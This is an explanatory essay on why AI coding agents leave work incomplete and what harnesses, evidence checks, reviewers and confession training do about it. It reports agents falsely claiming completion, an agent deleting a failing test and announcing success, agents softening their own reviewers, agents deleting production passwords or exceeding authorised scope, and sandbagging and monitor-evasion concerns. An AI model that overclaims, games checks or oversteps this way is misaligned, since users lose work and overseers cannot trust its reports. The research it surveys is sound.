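Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended work early as its context window filled, even when the harness summarised older text, so resetting to a fresh context was essential. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Anthropic removed the resets. Greenblatt still had this problem with Opus 4.5, perhaps because the tasks or the harness differed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of how assumptions built into a harness go out of date.

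Anthropic's harness for building applications also divided the work into stages. Before each stage, the builder and a separate evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" meant. One stage, a level editor for a game maker, had 27 criteria. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the stages but kept the planner, because without it the builder attempted a less ambitious application.

### Separate reviewers

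Agents tend to praise their own work. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder criticise its own work, though the evaluator's prompt needed several rounds of changes. In a music program, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

Greenblatt reports that when the working agent launches its own reviewer, it sometimes gives instructions that produce a gentler review, and that reviewers often miss cheating unless the prompt says what kind to look for. A persuasive write-up has occasionally fooled even a reviewer that had been told what to look for. It seems sensible for the harness to write the reviewer's instructions and to show the reviewer the work before the agent's account of it.

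The review can also fail without anyone noticing. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a system should confirm that the reviewer received all the material, returned a usable response and was independent of the first model. It reports three faults in its own software that could make a failed review look successful.

Guo and colleagues tested AI models as reviewers of real code changes, many of which left out required behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B saw only the change and accepted all nine incomplete changes in a small test set. Qwen-32B caught only 17% of omissions even with the agent's full record. When the researchers organised the evidence and added unchecked warnings about possible gaps, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defective changes but also rejected 86% of correct ones.

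Results from the projects' official tests helped a lot. With them, two of the six reviewers correctly classified all 122 changes in a separate test set. But new work usually has no official tests. When the system generated its own tests, it caught 76% of defective changes but also rejected 66% of correct ones, which is not much better than rejecting 70% of all changes at random.

### Checks that the agent cannot edit

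In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) compared reviewers with a stricter check on small questions about made-up data. Under this check, the agent must link each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. A program then recalculates the answer from those records and lets the agent stop only if everything matches. The agent can't change the records or the list of what the answer must contain.

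Each method started 66 runs from unfinished work and 66 from finished work.

| What decides whether the agent may stop | Unfinished work approved too early | Finished work sent back | Supported answers, out of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient critic from an existing agent program | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Model that reads the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Check against recorded evidence | 0 | 0 | 97 |

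In a separate test, a model asked to check its own work approved 252 of 288 faulty results, the same number as were approved by accepting every claim of completion. The evidence check approved none. On average, it used 4,653 more tokens per run than the self-check, took 2.3 seconds longer and cost a quarter of a cent more. This is the clearest controlled comparison of ways to decide when an agent should stop, but it favours the evidence check, because the questions had exact answers and most of the faults were kinds that check looks for.

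For the billing review, the harness could compare its log of opened files with the folder and send the agent back until all 40 files appear in the log. This check uses almost no tokens, and the agent can't pass it by falsely claiming to have opened every file. An agent could still open every file and read only a few lines of each, so the log should also record which lines it read. Even then, the log can't show whether the agent noticed a defect.

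A check is weaker if an agent keeps the log. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), the user approves each written plan, and a subagent receives one task and a list of files it may change. The run should stop if a check finds an undeclared change. But the agent that coordinates the run writes the log of these checks and decides whether to stop.

When checking reports takes a lot of work, those that claim completion should be checked first. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure contradicted it. A detector such as FaithDetector could help check claims that a simple program can't.

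### Training models to admit gaps

Rewarding GPT-5 Thinking for admitting when it couldn't do a task seems to have made it less deceptive. In OpenAI's coding tests, it was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle. In a sample of ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's. About a fifth of the monitor's flags were wrong in a test on labelled conversations.

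Later models did worse on some tests with missing charts and impossible coding tasks, but such comparisons depend heavily on definitions. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that a stricter definition of deception lowered the measured deception rate on one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in its tests of GPT-6 Astra does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

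Rewarding a model for admitting that its work is incomplete can also encourage it to stop early. The confessions that OpenAI tested in December 2025 avoid this because the reward for the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. After answering, the model is prompted by a system message to list its instructions, say whether it followed each one, and note any doubts. A second reward model scores this report only for honesty. In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those numbers although the counts were wrong, then admitted this in its confession.

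In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare rewarding a model's confessions to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the model keep its reward for the original misbehaviour. An agent that falsely claimed to have read 40 files could therefore be rewarded for the claim and again for confessing. The user benefits only if the product requests the confession and shows it to them.

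Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. That figure appears to be a share of all responses, so if the model broke instructions in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model's answers got worse while their scores from the grader rose, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. OpenAI thinks this is because the truth is usually easier to support with evidence than a consistent false story. The experiment used relatively little computation, so it is unclear whether the effect would survive heavier training.

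Graders could also inspect more of the agent's record. In tests of GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that monitors worked substantially better when they could see the model's reasoning or all its messages than when they saw only its actions. This doesn't conflict with the poor results from full records in the study by Guo and colleagues, because reasoning may reveal a decision to cut a corner, but the record won't include a case that the agent never considered.

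Feedback on individual steps depends on correct labels. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned coding agents on examples of stopping after their tests had passed twice on the same code, and of continuing before that. This cut costs by 30% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.2 percentage points, averaged over six training runs. When the researchers put the stopping examples at random points, the agent learned to give up.

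### Time, money and bloat

Much of the extra checking that AI assistants do doesn't change their work. Yang and colleagues found that in runs where its tests passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average after the first pass. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In at least 80% of those runs in the first harness, the model then submitted the same code it had when the tests first passed.

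In a new set of 386 runs, stopping after two passes on the same code saved 23%, and the share of tasks solved was one percentage point lower. The true loss could be more than two points, so some of the extra work may have been useful.

Anthropic had a single agent and its first full harness, with a planner, builder and evaluator, each build a game maker. The harness cost over 20 times as much, but its game worked, while the single agent's didn't respond to the player. A later version of the harness took about four hours and $124 to build the music program. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. At 20 times the cost, the $2.73 billing review would come to about $55, which is hard to justify if the main problem is unread files, since checking a log would find those for almost nothing.

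More checking can also make the result worse. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 often skipped parts of the task without a thorough checklist, but that a very thorough one reduced its overall performance because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. A shorter checklist with separate checks by other agents was the best compromise. It mostly solved the problem but still caused delays and bloat. These findings are one user's judgement, without measurements. No published study compares prompts, harness checks and training on the same long tasks.

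### Agents that do too much

Overeagerness is the opposite failure, in which an agent completes a harmless request but also does things the user didn't authorise. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of four agents deleted the passwords.

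Qu and colleagues did about 7,500 runs across 500 such scenarios. On a matched set, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what the user had authorised, and in none when it did. The rate also depended on the harness, ranging from 1.1% to 27.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates, but it also takes more of the user's time. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of its tests, although it searched for scenarios that would provoke such behaviour.

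An agent can put in a lot of effort without doing damage. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked Claude Fable 5 why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. The agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, edited the application's templates and built a small web server to collect measurements. An older model, Opus, took over partway and finished. The fix was two lines long, and the session would have cost about $12 at full price.

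Some newer models became more likely to exceed what users asked for before OpenAI reported an improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act when the user had only asked a question, and to ignore limits on what code it could change. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed the user's intent, though still at low rates. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

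Chen and colleagues attribute agents' excessive persistence to training that rewards finishing the task. Stop hooks and demands for thoroughness could plausibly add to the problem, but none of these studies tests that. Researchers could run the same tasks with and without each remedy and count both the requested items the agent skipped and the changes nobody asked for.

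## Whether "laziness" describes what models do

When users call an assistant lazy, they may mean only that it did less than they asked. Calling a person lazy usually means that they could do a task and have good reason to, but avoid it because the effort would be unpleasant or burdensome. Someone who stays in bed with flu isn't lazy, and neither is someone who ignores a pointless form.

An agent that reads 26 of 40 files seems to meet the first two conditions, because it has the tools to open the other 14 and the user has asked it to. It is much harder to show that the agent left them unread to avoid effort.

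### Why effort feels costly to people

*The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* (Dreisbach and Jurczyk, 2021) describes a "law of least effort", which holds that people always choose the least demanding option, but notes obvious exceptions, such as climbing mountains and playing chess for fun. A theory of effort therefore has to explain why hard work is only sometimes unpleasant.

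Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that mental effort is the feeling of an opportunity cost. Someone filling in a tax return can't use the same mental processes for anything else at the same time. On this theory, the brain compares the value of continuing with the value of the alternatives, and the person feels the result as effort. The return should therefore feel harder to finish when something good is on television.

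Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, raise two objections. First, if effort depended on relative value, cycling up a steep hill to a party would feel effortless once the party was good enough, but the climb hurts however good the party is. Second, many costs don't feel like effort. A child who abandons homework for television risks a telling-off, but watching television isn't effortful. Holton and Holton argue that people feel effort when they resist a signal, such as fatigue, pain or boredom, that prompts them to do something else.

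The calculation in the first theory could apply to a model. A model could learn to estimate whether another tool call is worth its tokens, and a length penalty rewards models that act as if they had learned this. But Holton and Holton describe a lazy person as giving in to a signal like boredom. A model would need a similar signal to be lazy in that sense, and stopping after file 18 doesn't show that it has one.

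Effort also has different drawbacks for people and models. An agent with one task has nothing better to do, although tokens spent on one file leave less room for the others. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists further limits on human effort, including energy, processing capacity and processes that gradually weaken as a task goes on. A model uses energy, but the provider pays for it and the model doesn't run out. A model's loss of accuracy as its context window fills looks a little like fatigue, but a new copy with an empty window can take over immediately.

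### What the word could mean for a model

In its narrowest sense, "lazy" describes only a model's output. Aider's benchmark measured laziness in this sense by counting placeholder comments in code. Using the word this way requires no theory about what goes on inside a model, but it can't explain why GPT-4 left code out, because it only means that GPT-4 did so.

A stronger reading treats laziness as a disposition that need not involve feeling. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict a system by assuming it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, an approach he called the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict a chess program, for example, is to assume it wants to win. For Dennett, if this approach predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. On this view, a model would be lazy if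 assuming it wants to avoid work predicted its behaviour well.

This version is more useful than the label because evidence can contradict it. Suppose each file in a review has a 5% chance of containing a serious defect, and the agent reads files of 3,000 tokens but skips those of 9,000. It behaves as if saving 1,000 tokens were worth between 0.6% and 1.7% of the value of finding a defect. Suppose it could also run a test that uses 2,000 tokens and has a 10% chance of finding an equally serious defect. At either end of that range, the test is well worth running. If the agent still skips it, a general reluctance to use tokens doesn't explain its behaviour, and the cause may be something specific to tests.

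A third possibility is that models imitate people who were saving effort. The winter break hypothesis about GPT-4 was a version of this idea. Imitation could explain some placeholder comments, but programmers often abbreviate code to save the reader's time, so even the people being imitated may not have been lazy. Imitation is a weaker explanation for why an agent stops partway through a 40-file review, since reinforcement learning has also shaped how agents behave.

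Finally, "lazy" may be a misleading metaphor. In 2023 it gave users a quick way to report a real problem before anyone knew its cause. It does more harm as a diagnosis, because it leads users to urge or bribe the model when the cause may be an output limit or a product setting. For example, encouragement would not have fixed the bug behind some of the Claude Code complaints in 2026.

### Cantrill's argument that models are not lazy enough

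In *The peril of laziness lost*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) thinks that models aren't lazy enough. He starts from a joke by Larry Wall, the creator of the programming language Perl, who listed laziness among the virtues of a programmer. Lazy programmers, in this sense, work hard on a simple design now so that they and others have less to do later. Cantrill argues that models lack this motive because "work costs nothing to an LLM", so they keep adding code and make systems "larger, not better".

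Cantrill's example is Garry Tan, who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with AI. Another engineer examined the resulting website and found that a single page load included several test harnesses, a stray text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of which was an empty file.

*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes similar bloat but calls it laziness. In its tests, agents extended their own programs over 93 stages across 20 problems. Nearly 25% of GLM-4.7's code was duplicated, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.5's program grew from 627 lines to 5,204. When Opus needed a slightly different version of a 65-line function, it wrote a 75-line near-copy, although adding an option to the original would have been enough. The post calls this lazy because the agent avoided redesigning the code, while Cantrill would say the agent had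 no reason to keep the code short.

One reply to Cantrill is that training can teach a model to limit its work. A model that learned to use fewer tokens under a length penalty will keep doing so after training, when nobody is scoring it. It doesn't feel work as a burden, but it still behaves as if longer outputs were penalised.

This answers only part of the argument, because a length penalty usually covers only the current task. Suppose copying a function uses 1,000 tokens now and another 1,000 in each of the next five changes, while combining the two versions uses 3,000 now and none later. Copying uses fewer tokens on the first task, but 6,000 over all six, twice as many as combining. Training would therefore favour copying if it scored each task separately, but combining if it scored the whole series. Cantrill is probably right about many current agents but too pessimistic in saying that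 models "inherently" lack useful laziness. Developers could test this by training agents on long series of changes to the same program and measuring how much code they duplicate.

### Unused ability

Calling a model lazy, and not merely weak, implies that it can do the work it leaves out. There is strong evidence that models can. GPT-4o wrote a much longer essay when Ma and Liu urged it to be exhaustive, and agents that leave files unread often have plenty of budget left.

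In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use "model laziness" to mean getting a simple question about an image wrong despite being able to describe the image correctly. Their test, LazyBench, includes several kinds of task about the same subject in an image, from yes/no questions to a full description. The models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3, sometimes failed in this way. Zhao and colleagues also attributed about half of one smaller model's failures on an established image benchmark to model laziness.

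Prompting the models to reason step by step effectively avoided the problem, which suggests that they may have lacked room to reason rather than been reluctant to. A model that answers "yes" or "no" straight away has only one token in which to respond, but one that writes a description can note relevant details and use them. LazyBench shows that the models had unused ability, but not why they didn't use it. Its results are also two years old, and many current models reason before they answer.

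### Tips, deadlines and other incentives

People usually work harder when more depends on the result. If models did too, that would support the idea that they are disposed to avoid effort, because a larger reward would make the same work more worthwhile.

Responses to tips and emotional appeals are weak evidence that models are lazy. Aider's emotional prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores, but it combined a tip with several other appeals, so the effect of the tip alone is unknown. A model can't use the money, so if the offer changes an answer, the reason may be that such wording resembles text in which people gave fuller answers.

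*Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* reports a personal experiment that gave Claude the same coding tasks with different statements about how much time it had. Only the prompts that gave it plenty of time scored at or near the top on every task. Reviewers found the same kinds of technical bug under all the prompts, and none described the work as rushed. The author had expected deadlines to produce missing features and relaxed prompts to produce unnecessary ones. These results fit the idea that wording can affect quality, but they don't look like the result of cutting corners to save time.

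A better experiment would change one incentive at a time. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) has a suitable design, with 24 coding tasks and tests hidden from the agent. Its main prompts use identical wording for the goal, the acceptance criteria and the test command, then add a request, such as one for deep thinking, maximum certainty or the smallest sufficient change. Researchers could add the promise of a tip to the same tasks and compare the results and the work done.

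Training reward may be the closest thing a model has to a wage. Højmark and colleagues showed that o3's behaviour depended on what it believed graders reward, but they didn't test effort. A more relevant test would be to tell one copy of a model that graders reward thorough work and another that they reward quick work, then count the files each copy reads.

### Du's study of task framing

Some people do less when nobody will check their work. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, 2026) provides some evidence on whether an agent does the same. Du was investigating social media claims that Claude was sabotaging AI research, but the experiment also changed what the agent believed about human review.

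Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, did two kinds of task. In one, called KernelBench, it had to write faster code for parts of neural networks. The code counted only if it compiled, gave correct answers on new inputs and ran faster than the standard version. In the other, it had to repair a bug that Du had planted in a small training program. Some prompts contained only the task. Others added that the code would become training data for a new model, and some of these also said that no human would review it.

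Du later added a fourth prompt, which described the code as training data but said that a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) summarises the expanded study of 855 sessions. With a 60-minute limit on KernelBench, about nine in ten attempts succeeded under every prompt. When the prompt said that nobody would review the work, the agent took 25% longer and used 22% more turns than on the plain task. When the prompt said that the work would be reviewed, the agent finished slightly sooner than on the plain task, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agent repaired the planted bug in all 162 sessions.

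We would expect the opposite from a worker who slacks off when the boss is away. Du suggests the agent may have spent more time checking its work, but does not settle on a cause.

The success rate on KernelBench did fall in an earlier run, from 92% with the plain task to 69% when the prompt mentioned unreviewed training data, but at least part of the apparent decline was probably due to extra work that ran past the 20-minute limit. *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 39% of the sessions with the longer prompt reached the limit, compared with 5% of those with the plain one. Of seven interrupted sessions that had saved some code, five passed anyway. In a larger rerun, the gap was 7%, with a confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better.

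The study is a limited test of laziness. Each task had a single product, so the agent had no list of tedious files to skip, and the bug was easy enough that every session fixed it. In the first KernelBench run, comments in the checking script described the study's purpose, which may have affected the agent's behaviour. Du also tested only one model, and the Goodhart Labs result for Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that other models may respond differently when they believe someone is measuring their behaviour.

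### A common cause

Calling a model lazy suggests that one disposition explains its short essays, placeholders, skipped files and weak tests, in the way that one trait might explain a person's unwashed dishes and late reports.

The known causes of incomplete work are mostly separate. A few thousand long examples removed the 2,000-word ceiling in the LongWriter study, and a different edit format reduced placeholders in Aider's study. Neither change would obviously make an agent open more files. There is some support for treating laziness as a single trait, because at least one control affects several kinds of work at once: a lower effort setting on Claude models reduces both reasoning and tool calls.

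A direct experiment would be to train a model only on complete reviews of folders and then see whether it also wrote complete lists and ran better tests. If it did, a shared disposition would be a good explanation for these faults. If it didn't, developers would need to fix each fault separately. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is reasonable to describe many outputs as "lazy", but the word is a poor explanation of why models produce them.

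### More exact terms

A more specific term usually points to a more specific repair.

| What happened | Term | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The report breaks off in the middle of a sentence | Truncation | Raise the output limit |
| A comment replaces code that should be there | Placeholder | Change the edit format, or run the code |
| The agent ends the review after 18 of 40 files | Early stopping | Compare its log with the folder and send it back |
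| The agent tests only ordinary inputs | Shallow checking | Raise the effort level, or add independent tests |
| The agent reads 26 files and says it read 40 | Overclaim | Check the report against the log, and penalise false claims in training |

The last two columns overlap in practice, because an agent that stops early often overclaims as well. Separating the terms is still useful, because fixing one fault doesn't always fix the other.

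In one session that Transluce examined, an agent had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted one that was failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted ✅". Calling the agent "lazy" would be a guess about why it gave up on that test. "Overselling" identifies the problem for the user, who has one test fewer and doesn't know it. Greenblatt's term, apparent-success-seeking, also predicts where the agent will put in effort. It might write a long, polished report on files it barely read, whereas a lazy agent should save work wherever it can.

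Asking the agent why it was lazy is unlikely to settle the question. Cornelißen reports a warning from the software founder Drew Breunig that after a long, disappointing session a model will almost always apologise, even for good decisions. Comparing repeated runs that differ in one setting is slower but much more informative.

Calling a model lazy also affects who is blamed. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Project Lazy*, which studies how people use the word, notes that it can suggest a personal or moral failure and can affect whether someone receives support or blame. *How to Go From Lazy to Idle* (2014) argues that laziness presupposes the ability to choose not to be lazy. It is unclear whether a model has that ability in any sense that would justify blaming it. The people who build and use the model do have choices, since a developer sets the length penalty, a product team sets the default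 effort level and a user may set the budget.

Saying that a model "overclaims" blames it less than saying it "lies", because overclaiming doesn't require intent. The developer is still responsible for a product that gives users false information. "Sabotage" and "sandbagging" are much more serious accusations and need evidence of a purpose. During the dispute that led to Du's study, an Anthropic employee denied that the company trains Claude to sabotage work. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, replied that quietly giving worse results on work that competes with the developer's business would be sabotage, but openly refusing to do the work would not.

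Cornelißen notes that Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research during training, and that Du did not test that model. If a researcher gets poor results from Fable 5.2 on AI research, calling it lazy would be a mistake with practical consequences, because changing the prompt or effort setting is unlikely to restore an ability that Anthropic deliberately held back.
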